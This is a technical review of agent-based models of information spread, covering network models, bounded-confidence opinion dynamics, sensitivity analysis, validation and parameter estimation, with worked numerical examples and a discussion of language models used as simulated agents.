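# Agent-based models of AI-mediated information spread: validity, parameter sensitivity and calibration

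## What an agent-based model of information spread is and how it is tested

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which individual agents follow rules and interact, and group patterns arise from those interactions. The agents may represent voters, households, social media users or automated accounts. Researchers use these models to study the spread of information because outcomes such as how many people repeat a false claim depend on long chains of encounters that surveys do not record.

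The method goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which households of two groups moved whenever too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Sharp segregation appeared even when each household wanted only about three in ten neighbours of its own kind. The method grew quickly as computers became widely available, and in the 1990s and early 2000s it gained its own journal and a European association. Growth stalled from about 2010. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, connect this with a complaint that modellers had often based their agents' rules on what seemed sensible to them, with no clear link to data or social theory, just as digital records were making data plentiful. Attempts to replicate published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs. Language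 models have revived the field since about 2023, and the same complaint has returned.

### The parts of a model, and a run by hand

Suppose five agents, A to E, each either share a false claim or do not. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), treats this kind of spread as opinion change with two possible opinions. Other models represent an opinion as a point on a survey's 11-point scale or as any number between 0 and 1.

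Each agent has two initial attributes, a starting state and a threshold. Only A shares the claim at the outset. The threshold is the fraction of an agent's neighbours that must already share the claim before the agent does. In a real study, the computer would draw the thresholds at random from a distribution that the modeller picks. The network has five links: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. The update rule compares the fraction of sharing neighbours with the threshold, and an agent that has started to share never stops. Under the schedule, all agents act at once, based on what their neighbours did in the previous step. The outcome measure is the percentage of agents that share after two steps.

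| Agent | Neighbours | Threshold | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | none | shares | shares | shares |
| B | A, C | 0.5 | no | shares (1 of 2) | shares |
| C | A, B, D | 0.6 | no | no (1 of 3) | shares (2 of 3) |
| D | C, E | 0.3 | no | no (0 of 2) | no (0 of 2) |
| E | D | 0.8 | no | no (0 of 1) | no (0 of 1) |

The outcome is 60%. With more time D would follow at step 3 and E at step 4, and the claim would reach everyone.

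Small changes to the model can stop this spread. If C's threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.6, two sharing neighbours out of three are no longer enough, and the claim never spreads beyond 40% of the agents. Adding a sixth link, between B and D, stops the spread at 20%, because only one of B's three neighbours then shares, which is below B's threshold of 0.5. The schedule also matters. If the agents act one after another in alphabetical order, each seeing the latest state of the others, all five share within the first step.

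A computer does the same for thousands of agents. Each execution is called a run, and a run's seed is the number that determines all its random draws.

### Three stylised networks

Researchers seldom know who talks to whom, so many use a stylised network, which is built from a simple rule rather than from observed ties.

In the random network model of the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, the link probability p is the same for every pair of agents. In a network of N agents, each agent has p(N − 1) neighbours on average. Five agents form ten pairs, so at p = 0.5 there are 1,024 equally likely networks. These include the network in the table and the six-link network in which the claim does not spread.

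In large random networks, a small change in p can have a large and abrupt effect. Erdős and Rényi (1960) found in *On the evolution of random graphs* that many structural properties go from almost never present to almost always present as the number of links crosses a threshold. The best-known threshold lies where the average agent has one neighbour. Among 1,000 agents, p = 0.0005 gives an average of half a neighbour and leaves only small fragments, so a claim cannot spread beyond the fragment where it starts. At p = 0.002, the average is two neighbours, and about 800 of the agents belong to a single cluster.

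Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed the small-world network in 1998. It starts from a ring on which each agent has links to its nearest neighbours. For each link, the computer then moves one end to a random agent with some probability. (Papers also call this rewiring probability p, but it is different from the link probability.) For 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, the average path between two agents is about 50 links on the original ring and about 3 when every link has moved. The first few moved links act as shortcuts and cause most of that drop, while an agent's neighbours are still mostly linked to each other. A few shortcuts therefore make a simulated disease spread much faster. Whether they do the same for a rumour depends on the update rule. Under a threshold rule, a shortcut can also hinder the spread, as the link between B and D did.

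Neither network contains hubs, agents with vastly more links than the rest. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert reported hubs among film actors, web pages and scientific citations. In all three, the share of members with k links falls as a power of k, with an exponent between 2.1 and 3. Their scale-free network reproduces this pattern with two rules. The network grows by one agent at a time, and each new agent makes m links and prefers agents that already have many links, so that an agent with twice as many is twice as likely to get the next one. In the long run, the share of agents with k links approaches 2m²/k³. With m = 5, the average agent has about ten links, and roughly one agent in 400 has 100 or more. In a random network with the same average, an agent with 100 links practically never occurs. Barabási and Albert also tested the model with each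 rule removed in turn. Without the preference, the hubs vanished. Without growth, the power law appeared only at first, before the network filled up with links.

### One pattern, several mechanisms

That experiment shows that growth and preference together are enough to produce the power law. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often take this kind of result as evidence that a network with a power law arose in this way, but the experiment does not establish that.

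*Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) gives a rule in which each newcomer picks an agent at random and links to one of that agent's neighbours. Popular agents still gain more links, even though newcomers never compare popularity, because they are neighbours of more agents. In the five-agent network, a newcomer links to C, which has three links, with probability 0.3, and to E, which has one, with probability 0.1. The probabilities are only roughly proportional to the number of links in so small a network, and D, with two links, has a probability of 0.27. Vazquez derives similar results for networks that grow when friends of friends meet or when existing members are duplicated.

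Link counts alone therefore cannot show which rule produced a network, but other features might. Local rules of this kind also produce clustering and correlations between the link counts of neighbours, and networks that grow by preferential attachment differ in several respects from random networks with the same link counts. Requiring a model to match more patterns at once leaves fewer mechanisms that could explain them all.

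The same holds for models of opinion and behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg write that an agent-based model can show that an explanation is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. Identifiability is whether the available data can distinguish one mechanism, or one parameter value, from another.

### Verification, sensitivity analysis, calibration and validation

Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines verification as making sure that the computer program and its implementation are correct. For example, a programmer could run the code on the five agents in the table above and check that it returns 60%. A stronger check is for someone else to rewrite the program from the model's description. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, list both this kind of replication and comparison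 between models among the accepted methods. A verified program does what its author intended, but the author's assumptions about people may still be wrong.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the results change when parameters or starting conditions change. The variations on the five-agent example were a small sensitivity analysis. Sargent recommends that modellers find the parameters with large effects and set them accurately before using the model. Running the model with different seeds is also part of sensitivity analysis, because a wide spread among runs with otherwise identical settings casts doubt on any single result. The number of runs is a practical obstacle, since two parameters with ten values each make 100 combinations, four make 10,000, and each combination needs several runs. A conclusion is robust if it holds under reasonable alternative designs.

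Calibration means setting parameter values from data. The thresholds in the example could come from an experiment that measures when people repost a claim. The modeller could also tune them, which means adjusting them until the simulated spread resembles a recorded one. That resemblance is not evidence for the model, because the thresholds were chosen to produce it.

Validation tests whether a model's mechanisms and results match the real system well enough for the model's purpose. It requires evidence that was not used to tune the model. Researchers use the term inconsistently. One scheme in the review *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016) counts calibration and verification as levels of validation, so a model reported as "validated" may only have been fitted to data.

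Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, separated calibration from validation. They tested four models of opinion change: two bounded-confidence models, in which agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by no more than a confidence bound, ε; one model with a rule derived from experimental data; and the Duggins model, which combines several psychological traits. They fitted each model to early waves of opinion data, then gave it one wave and had it predict the next. They compared its error with that of a "no-change" model, which repeats the previous wave. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the no-change error, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the no-change model.

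They first tested the procedure on artificial data that the models themselves had generated. When opinions moved enough, the fitted parameters predicted about as well as the true ones. They then used six questions from the European Social Survey, which has run about every two years since 2002. Answers to these questions had shifted markedly, including those on trust in other people in Hungary and attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom. All four models scored around zero. Fitting had mostly produced parameter values that switched off the influence between agents, which turns any of these models into the no-change model.

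That result has an identifiability problem. In a bounded-confidence model, influence stops if ε is close to zero, and in one of the two models it also stops if the number of encounters per wave is close to zero. Both cases produce the same predictions, so we cannot determine from the data which parameter is close to zero.

The failure counts more against some models than others. The bounded-confidence models behave much the same from run to run, so a score of zero is fairly strong evidence against them, at least on these six questions. The Duggins model redraws its agents' traits in every run. Even with the correct parameters and data the model had itself generated, 72% of its runs did worse than a prediction of no change, so the test cannot distinguish a wrong mechanism from a noisy one for that model. The survey also samples different people each time, so it records how the distribution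 of opinions moved but not who persuaded whom. Moor-Smith and Carpentras write that real dynamics "appear to be completely incompatible" with the tested models. That seems about right for the two bounded-confidence models but too strong for the Duggins model.

Much of what is called validation is weaker than this. Larooij and Törnberg distinguish internal validation, which uses only the model's own behaviour, from external validation, which uses outside evidence such as platform records, survey data or the judgement of people who know the system. They also distinguish subjective from objective methods. An expert's judgement that an animated run looks reasonable is external but subjective evidence, usually called face validity. A statistical comparison of simulated and recorded reposting chains is external and objective. Sensitivity analysis can be objective and still internal, and a model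 can pass every internal test without resembling any real society.

For objective tests, Sargent says modellers should set the required accuracy before building the model or very early in the process. Such a test can reject a valid model or accept an invalid one. The second risk falls on the model's users, and Sargent considers it the one to keep small. In practice, there are often too few data for a formal test, so modellers compare graphs by eye.

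### What a model is for

Sargent also requires a model to be validated separately for each question it is supposed to answer. The evidence needed depends on the kind of question.

One run can be enough to show that something is possible. If its arithmetic is correct, the five-agent example proves that an extra link can stop a claim from spreading, but it is not evidence of how often this happens among people. Schelling's model likewise refuted the assumption that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice, but did not show what had caused segregation in any actual city. Larooij and Törnberg point out that readers have nonetheless taken it as an account of causes, one that leaves out structural racism and redlining, the refusal of mortgages in certain districts.

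A model meant to explain a mechanism needs independent evidence, such as experiments, that people follow the rule it assumes. It should reproduce more than one pattern, and do so across a reasonable range of parameter values, since a match that depends on one exact setting may be a coincidence. Modelers should also consider rival mechanisms.

Forecasting is less demanding in one way, because a model can forecast well without the right mechanism. The test is whether the model beats a simple baseline on data the modeller had not seen. Old data that the modeller has set aside provide a weaker test, because modellers find it hard not to adjust the model again after a poor result.

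A model can forecast well and still be unable to test a policy. The no-change model did as well as any of its four rivals on the survey data, but it cannot predict the effect of a warning label or a new ranking algorithm, because nothing in it can be changed to represent either one. A policy model has to be right about how people respond when conditions change, often to conditions that nobody has observed. In Sargent's view, when no one can collect data on a system's behaviour, we usually cannot be very confident in a model of it. The best available evidence is probably a field experiment that tests, on part of the population, the same response that the policy relies on.

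### Three roles of AI

A model of information spread can include AI as a source of content, when chatbots make false statements or automated accounts post them, or as an adviser, when people ask a chatbot questions and change their minds after the answers. In both roles, AI is part of the world being studied. A modeller can represent it with a few measurable quantities, such as the share of answers that are false or the weight people give to advice. The tests described above apply to these models unchanged.

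The remaining role is that of a stand-in for people. Here the modeller replaces the agents' fixed rules with a language model, gives each agent a description of a person and often a memory, and lets the language model produce the agent's decisions and messages. Such an agent is a generative agent. AI is now part of the instrument, and a question arises that a threshold rule never posed in this form: does the language model do what the person in the description would have done? (If the agent represents an automated account that runs on a language model, the question of likeness to people falls away.)

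Larooij and Törnberg, who reviewed 35 simulations with generative agents, give several reasons to doubt them. Language models tend to write at greater length and more politely than people do, and when they impersonate members of a social group they often exaggerate its stereotypes. Researchers can't inspect the rule that an agent follows, as they could inspect a threshold of 0.6, so a surprising result is hard to trace to a cause. A language model's training data also probably include the research on echo chambers. If its agents then form echo chambers, the pattern may have emerged from their interaction, or the model may be reproducing its training data. A match with a well-known finding is therefore weaker evidence than the same match from a simple rule.

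Sensitivity analysis also becomes expensive, whereas for the threshold model above a laptop can run it for free. Larooij and Törnberg give a small example with 100 agents, ten short exchanges per agent per step, and 100 steps. One run requires 100,000 calls to a language model and costs about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model at June 2025 prices. Varying two parameters over ten values each, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, one run cost about $100, so the same analysis would have cost $100,000.

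## The bounded-confidence model: how starting opinions and link probability decide the result

Bounded-confidence models take very little computing power to run, so researchers have varied almost every assumption in them. The models forecast poorly in the tests by Moor-Smith and Carpentras, but they are useful for learning how much of a simulation's result can come from choices the modeller made before the first step.

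### The two update rules

An agent's opinion is a number x between 0 and 1, and agents ignore anyone whose opinion differs from their own by more than the confidence bound ε. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, agents meet in pairs. At each step the computer picks two agents, i and j, at random. If |xᵢ − xⱼ| < ε, both move:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

Two agents change their opinions only if those opinions are less than ε apart. Each then moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ is at most 0.5. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the computer picks agents at 0.30 and 0.50. They are 0.20 apart, so at μ = 0.5 both end at 0.40, and at μ = 0.2 they end at 0.34 and 0.46. Agents at 0.30 and 0.60 would not change. Each exchange preserves the pair's average, so the population's mean opinion stays constant.

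Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, have all agents update at once. Agent i adopts the average opinion of the set I(i) of agents within ε, which includes i:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|I(i)|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over all j in I(i)

Here is one step for five agents with ε = 0.25.

| Opinion | Opinions within 0.25 | New opinion |
|---|---|---|
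| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.467 |
| 0.60 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean has risen from 0.480 to 0.483, so this rule does not preserve it. Agents have to include their own opinion when averaging because they all update at the same time. Otherwise, two agents within range of each other would swap opinions forever.

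### Clusters from uniform starting opinions

Most studies draw the starting opinions uniformly between 0 and 1. Agents near either end have others with similar opinions on only one side, so they move inwards. They form dense groups a little way from each end, and these groups attract agents from the middle. All opinions still converge in the centre if ε is large, but if it is small, the population splits into clusters more than ε apart and opinions stop changing.

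Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, worked out the pattern for pairwise meetings at μ = 0.5. They did not simulate agents, but calculated how the share of an infinitely large population at each opinion changes over time. As ε falls, the final state changes as follows:

| ε | Final state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | one cluster at the centre |
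| just below 0.5 | tiny clusters also appear near both ends |
| about 0.266 | the central cluster splits into two large ones |
| about 0.222 | a small central cluster reappears |
| about 0.182 | the central cluster suddenly grows and pushes the other two outwards |

The sequence then repeats at ever shorter intervals of ε. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, 2003) gives a rule of thumb that the number of large clusters is the whole-number part of 1/(2ε), which is two at ε = 0.2 and five at ε = 0.1. The rule doesn't count the tiny clusters, which each hold around one ten-thousandth as many agents as their large neighbours. A run with 1,000 agents will often contain no tiny clusters.

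Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, consensus breaks down at a lower ε. Estimates of this threshold used to differ because some researchers divided the opinion scale into bins and tracked the share of the population in each. An even number of bins gave a threshold of about 0.22, and an odd number gave about 0.19. Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021), in *The bridges to consensus*, avoided bins by simulating up to 262,144 individual agents, and found a threshold of 0.1926.

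Starnini and colleagues note that the standard results for pairwise meetings assume an infinitely large population with uniform starting opinions, and that a small μ can also change the final clusters. A large μ makes the centre form so quickly that it leaves a few agents at the extremes, while a smaller μ gives those agents time to join the others.

### Different starting opinions with the same mean

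Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2012), in *The role of noise and initial conditions in the asymptotic solution*, kept the mean starting opinion at 0.5 and varied the spread. They used the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule and the starting density

P(x) = 1 + b[(x − ½)² − 1/12], with b between −6 and 12.

At b = 0 the distribution is uniform. At b = −6 most agents start near the centre and almost none at the ends, and at b = 12 the reverse holds. The standard deviation ranges from 0.22 to 0.39, compared with 0.29 for the uniform distribution. Across this family, the value of ε at which consensus gives way to several clusters ranged from 0.135 to 0.495. At ε = 0.3, populations with the same average starting opinion and the same rule can therefore end in either agreement or a lasting split.

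In an extreme case, half the agents start at exactly 0.3, half start at 0.7, and ε is 0.35. Neither group ever influences the other, so the population starts in its final state.

Carro and colleagues also tried lopsided distributions with a mean of 0.5, and the threshold ranged from 0.245 to 0.425. Replacing the symmetric curve with a centred triangle made little difference. Spread and symmetry therefore seem to matter more than the exact shape. Spread alone does not determine the outcome, because a symmetric and a lopsided population with equal variance can end differently. A paper that reports a consensus threshold of 0.27 without the starting distribution is therefore leaving out necessary information. Modellers have little excuse for this omission, because surveys can measure opinions directly, while ε is much harder to measure.

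### Noise and newcomers

People also change their minds for reasons other than conversation. In a second version of the model, Carro and colleagues gave the agent picked at each step a 1% chance of returning to a preferred opinion instead of interacting. They drew the preferred opinions uniformly. The range of thresholds shrank from 0.135–0.495 to 0.235–0.315 for symmetric starts, and to 0.295–0.315 for lopsided starts. This noise puts a few agents into the gap between clusters, where they can interact with both sides and draw them together. When ε is above about 0.31, even a population that starts out split eventually reaches consensus.

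Adding noise makes the model less sensitive to starting opinions, but partly by making it depend on the agents' preferred opinions, which the modeller also had to assume. With noise of strength m, the mean opinion M follows dM/dt = m(Mₐ − M), where Mₐ is the mean of the preferred opinions. In the long run, the mean depends entirely on these preferred opinions. At m = 0.01, half of the gap between M and Mₐ closes about every 69 time steps. When Carro and colleagues ran the noisy model for 50,000 steps instead of 1,000, a population that started close to the centre had still not quite settled. Starting opinions would presumably still matter over a few weeks of an election campaign.

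*Bounded confidence model on growing populations* (Gandica and Deffuant, 2024) tested a growing population by adding agents with random opinions during the run. Secondary clusters, which appear erratically and contain very few agents in a fixed population, now appeared every time and contained many more. They formed about one confidence bound away from the main clusters, from newcomers who arrived there after the main clusters had stopped attracting anyone.

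Gandica and Deffuant also compared populations that started with 1,000 agents and with 5. The change from one main cluster to two came at ε between 0.25 and 0.29 for the larger starting population and between 0.29 and 0.33 for the smaller one. They link this difference to the initial number of agents. But the smaller population also doubled in its first round, while the larger one grew by 1%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of initial size from that of growth rate.

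The observed result can also depend on when the simulation ends. In *Bounded confidence dynamics generates opinion cascades on growing scale-free networks* (Hernandez, Deffuant and Gandica, 2025), newcomers preferred to link to popular agents with similar opinions. Minor clusters formed at the edges and stayed stable for a time, then suddenly merged with a major cluster when a newcomer linked the two. If a run had ended shortly before such a merger, the disagreement would have looked stable.

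### Networks and the number of agents

In every case so far except the last, any agent could meet any other. Schawe and colleagues restricted the Hegselmann–Krause rule to neighbours on a network, with uniformly distributed starting opinions and 1,000 runs per setting. They then estimated the threshold for an infinitely large population.

| Network | ε above which one opinion dominates |
|---|---|
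| Everyone linked to everyone | 0.193 |
| Square grid, 12 neighbours each | 0.080 |
| The same grid with 1% of links moved at random | 0.065 |
| Random network, 10 neighbours on average | 0.007 ± 0.050 |
| Scale-free network, 10 neighbours on average | 0.014 ± 0.026 |

On random and scale-free networks, the threshold is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rare chains of agents that bridge two clusters explain this result. When everyone can meet everyone, an agent between two clusters hears from all members of the closer one and soon joins it. On a sparse network, the agent may know only one member of that cluster and one other agent in the chain. It then stays between the clusters and slowly pulls them together. Larger networks contain more of these chains.

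The mergers take so long that, as Schawe and colleagues acknowledge, real societies might never reach the final state. Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, the threshold on random networks also falls but stays above zero, because one-to-one meetings prevent these bridges from forming. Most readers would consider the two rules interchangeable, but the choice between them can determine whether a large, narrow-minded population reaches consensus.

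Earlier work had suggested that sparse networks make agreement harder. In 2005 the physicist Santo Fortunato put the threshold on these networks at 0.5, well above the value for a fully mixed population. Fortunato counted how often every agent agreed, whereas Schawe and colleagues measured the size of the largest cluster. On the grid at ε = 0.3, that cluster contains more than 99% of agents, but a few agents with no suitable neighbour prevent unanimity. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they measure different outcomes.

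In *On the side-effects of compromising*, Perrier, Schawe and Hernández (2023) also let agents differ in open-mindedness and simulated up to 92,681 of them. In one set of 1,000 runs, they drew each agent's confidence bound between 0.05 and 0.35 and used random networks with an average of ten neighbours per agent. Influence could go one way, because an open-minded agent may listen to an extremist who does not listen back. The same settings produced three outcomes. In some runs, most opinions stayed near the centre without quite merging. In others, a large majority ended near one extreme. In the rest, the majority first moved to one extreme, and then a few open-minded agents with links to the opposite side pulled nearly everyone to the other.

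The pattern of outcomes with 1,024 agents was very different from that in large populations. Perrier and colleagues point out that studies typically use about 1,000 agents and rarely more than 10,000. Even in large populations, they would have missed most of their findings if they had relied on the usual outcome measure, the average size of the largest cluster. Agents belong to the same cluster only if their opinions differ by a thousandth or less, so a population in which most agents hold moderate but slightly different views counts as having no large cluster.

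### What the link probability does

In a random network of N agents with link probability p, the average agent has p(N − 1) contacts. With p = 0.1, that is 9.9 contacts among 100 agents and 99.9 among 1,000. A modeller who enlarges the population without changing p therefore changes both the population size and the average number of contacts. To keep 9.9 contacts among 1,000 agents, p must fall to about 0.0099.

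*Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (Molignini, 2025) reports a Hegselmann–Krause threshold that settles near 0.2 in large populations, which appears to conflict with the near-zero threshold that Schawe and colleagues found. The difference may arise because Schawe and colleagues held the average number of contacts fixed as the population grew, while Molignini varies the density of links. At a fixed density, each agent's contacts grow in proportion to the population, so a large network behaves more like a fully mixed one. Molignini also finds that extra links hinder consensus under some conditions.

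A random network of N agents has a giant component when agents average more than one contact each, which happens above a link probability p of about 1/N. The giant component is a connected cluster containing a sizeable share S of all agents, where S solves S = 1 − e^(−cS) and c is the average number of contacts. At a second threshold, near p = ln N/N, the last isolated agents disappear and the whole network becomes connected.

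| Agents | Giant component appears near | Whole network connects near |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.046 |
| 1,000 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00092 |

Between these two values, some agents have no contacts. The probability that an agent has none of its N − 1 possible links is (1 − p)^(N−1). For 100 agents and p = 0.02, that is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%, so on average 13 or 14 agents are isolated. Another 7 or 8 belong to small groups cut off from the main cluster. A false claim that starts with a random agent will therefore fail to reach the main cluster in roughly one run in five, whatever rules the agents use for believing it.

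Many studies discard networks that are not fully connected. In a random network of N agents with link probability p, the average number of isolated agents is m = N(1 − p)^(N−1). The chance that no agent is isolated is about e^(−m), which nearly equals the chance that the network is fully connected. With an average of ten contacts per agent, this chance is 23% for 32,768 agents and 5% for 65,536. Schawe and colleagues stopped at 32,768 agents on random networks for this reason. Discarding the networks with isolated agents also assumes a society in which everyone has someone to talk to.

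*Probabilistic Diffusion in Random Network Graphs* (Meghanathan, 2015) simulated the spread of information on connected random networks of 100 and 200 agents. Each agent who received the information had one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a fixed probability q. A run succeeded if the information reached every agent. Over 200 runs per setting, the success rate rose steeply with p and levelled off at about p = 0.30.

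That value depends on the size of the population. Deleting every link that fails to transmit leaves a random network with link probability pq, and the information reaches everyone if this thinner network is connected. The formula for full connection then gives approximate success rates. Here they are for q = 0.5, without the restriction to connected networks:

| Link probability p | 100 agents | 200 agents | 1,000 agents |
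|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 1% | 27% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 54% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.15 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.30 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At p = 0.05, increasing the population alone takes success from almost never to almost always. The same reasoning explains another of Meghanathan's findings, that starting with 10 or 20 informed agents instead of one hardly changed the success rate. Runs typically fail because one or two agents have no neighbour who tells them, and the extra starters are seldom those agents. The number of starters could matter more with a less strict outcome measure, such as reaching half the population.

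*A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation narrowly, as the error that builds up as a value passes from agent to agent along the shortest path. Each link adds or subtracts one unit of error, 1/(N − 1), and a score compares what agents perceive with the truth. With 5,000 agents and 25 networks per setting, the score was high in the sparsest connected networks. As the link probability p increased, the score fell to about 0.04, rose to a second, smaller peak near p = 0.031 and then declined towards zero. Sur and colleagues attribute the second peak to long paths that remain alongside new short cycles.

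The path lengths do not fit that explanation. At p = 0.031 the average agent has 155 contacts, and about 96% of all pairs are exactly two links apart. A more likely cause is the difference between paths with odd and even numbers of links. Over two links, the errors cancel half the time and otherwise add up to two units. Over three links, they never cancel completely, but three-quarters of the time they add up to only one unit. Sur and colleagues sorted perceived values into bins about two units wide, so an error of one unit probably counted as no error. If so, 75% of values count as correct over three links but only 50% over two, and the score worsens as paths shorten from three links to two. A calculation on this assumption puts the dip at p = 0.04 and the second peak at p = 0.032, almost exactly where they appear in the simulation. The second peak therefore probably results from the fixed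 error size and the bins, and modellers have little reason to expect it among people.

### How to measure sensitivity

A sensitivity analysis starts with an outcome measure and many seeds per setting. The number of seeds determines how small a difference the analysis can detect. If about half of all runs succeed, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is 20 percentage points with 25 runs, 7 with 200 and 3 with 1,000.

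Individual results are worth checking before they are averaged, because the average can describe a result that no run produces. At the Hegselmann–Krause threshold in a fully mixed population, Schawe and colleagues found two sharp peaks in the size of the largest cluster, which contained everyone in some runs and half the population in others. If the two outcomes are equally common, the average is 75%. Adding runs only makes that average more precise, with a margin of error of 1.6 points at 1,000 runs. The average can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found that the average number of clusters varies smoothly with ε, although each run ends with a whole number of them. A histogram of the individual results shows the problem, and the share of runs in each group is more useful than the average.

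The next step is to find the sources of variation between runs. Many programs use one seed for everything, so a new seed changes the agents' attributes, the network and the order of encounters together. With a separate seed for each, a modeller can vary them independently, for example by running 20 sets of attributes on each of 20 networks, with ten orders of encounters for every pair. The modeller can then split the total variance into parts due to attributes, networks, particular combinations of the two, and the order of encounters.

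The combination of starting opinions and network can account for the largest share of the variation in results. Suppose starting opinions A produce a largest cluster of 90% on network 1 and 50% on network 2, while starting opinions B produce 50% and 90%. Both sets of opinions average 70%, and so do both networks, so the result depends entirely on how they are paired. The reversals found by Perrier and colleagues probably depend on such pairings, since they require an open-minded agent to be linked to the right extremist. They tried to predict the outcome of individual runs with a small neural network, but 1,000 runs were too few for a conclusive answer.

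The simplest way to test sensitivity to a parameter is a one-at-a-time sweep, which varies that parameter and holds the rest at a baseline. For a single set of starting opinions, a sweep of ε may show flat stretches and sudden jumps. In the five-agent example above, every ε from 0.20 to just under 0.30 gives the same first step. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) describes a conjecture that for any starting opinions, only finitely many ranges of ε lead to different histories. A sweep with coarse steps can miss a narrow range.

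Sweeps that vary one parameter at a time also miss interactions. In Meghanathan's model with 100 agents, p = 0.05 and q = 0.25, the success rate is practically zero. Doubling either p or q alone leaves it under 1%, but doubling both raises it to 54%. A modeller who doubled only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither parameter matters.

Variance-based indices, introduced by the mathematician Ilya Sobol, capture such cases. The modeller draws all parameters at random from chosen ranges, independently of each other. For an outcome Y and a parameter Xᵢ, the first-order index is

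Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains alone. The total index adds every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

In the example, the four combinations of p and q give success rates of about 0, 0, 0 and 54%. If all four are equally likely, each parameter has a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between p and q. A common method for estimating both indices for k parameters requires n(k + 2) parameter settings, where n is often 1,000 or more. With n = 1,000, five parameters require 7,000 settings, each run with several seeds. The indices also depend on the chosen ranges, so a parameter can appear unimportant because the modeller barely varied it. The analysis should also vary the starting distribution, for instance through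 the parameter b used by Carro and colleagues.

Finally, the modeller should repeat the analysis at several population sizes, holding the average number of contacts fixed instead of p. On small grids, Schawe and colleagues saw what looked like two separate transitions, from many clusters to two and from two to one, but these transitions merged as the population grew. They estimated ε∞, the threshold for an unlimited population, by fitting the curve ε(N) = ε∞ + aN^(−b), with constants a and b, to the results at different population sizes N. This estimate is the right one to use for a platform with millions of users. For a rumour in a school of 300 pupils, the modeller should simulate 300 agents and accept that the outcome may differ widely from run to run.

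## Estimating a model's parameters from social media records

Modellers have to infer the confidence bound ε from people's behaviour, and social media hold long records of replies, reposts and hashtags. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales, 2023) compares two ways to estimate ε in the bounded-confidence model with pairwise meetings. Maximum likelihood uses the probability of each recorded event to find the ε that makes the whole record most probable. The method of simulated moments runs the model with many trial values of ε and keeps the one whose output best matches the record.

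### A record of four exchanges

Suppose a record contains four exchanges. Those at opinion distances 0.10 and 0.25 changed minds, and those at 0.30 and 0.40 did not. Under the original rule, ε must lie between 0.25 and 0.30, and every value in that range fits equally well. Only exchanges at distances inside that range would narrow it further, so more exchanges at 0.10 would not help.

The original rule is too rigid for real records. If one exchange at 0.35 changed minds and another at 0.30 did not, no value of ε could have produced both. Lenti and colleagues therefore used a softened rule, in which an exchange at distance d changes minds with probability

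κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(ε − d))).

This probability is 50% when d equals ε. The steepness ρ determines how fast it falls as d grows. They used ρ = 16, which gives a probability of 83% when d is 0.1 below ε and 17% when d is 0.1 above it.

For maximum likelihood, the modeller multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded outcomes:

L(ε) = Π κⱼ^(sⱼ) (1 − κⱼ)^(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is 1 if exchange j changed minds and 0 if it did not. The estimate is the ε with the largest L. Here are three candidates for the four exchanges:

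| ε | Change at 0.10 | Change at 0.25 | No change at 0.30 | No change at 0.40 | Likelihood L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The maximum is at about 0.27. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of this estimate as 1/(ρ² Σ κⱼ(1 − κⱼ)). For the four exchanges, the standard error is about 0.08, so 0.20 and 0.35 both remain plausible. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 250 exchanges at similar distances.

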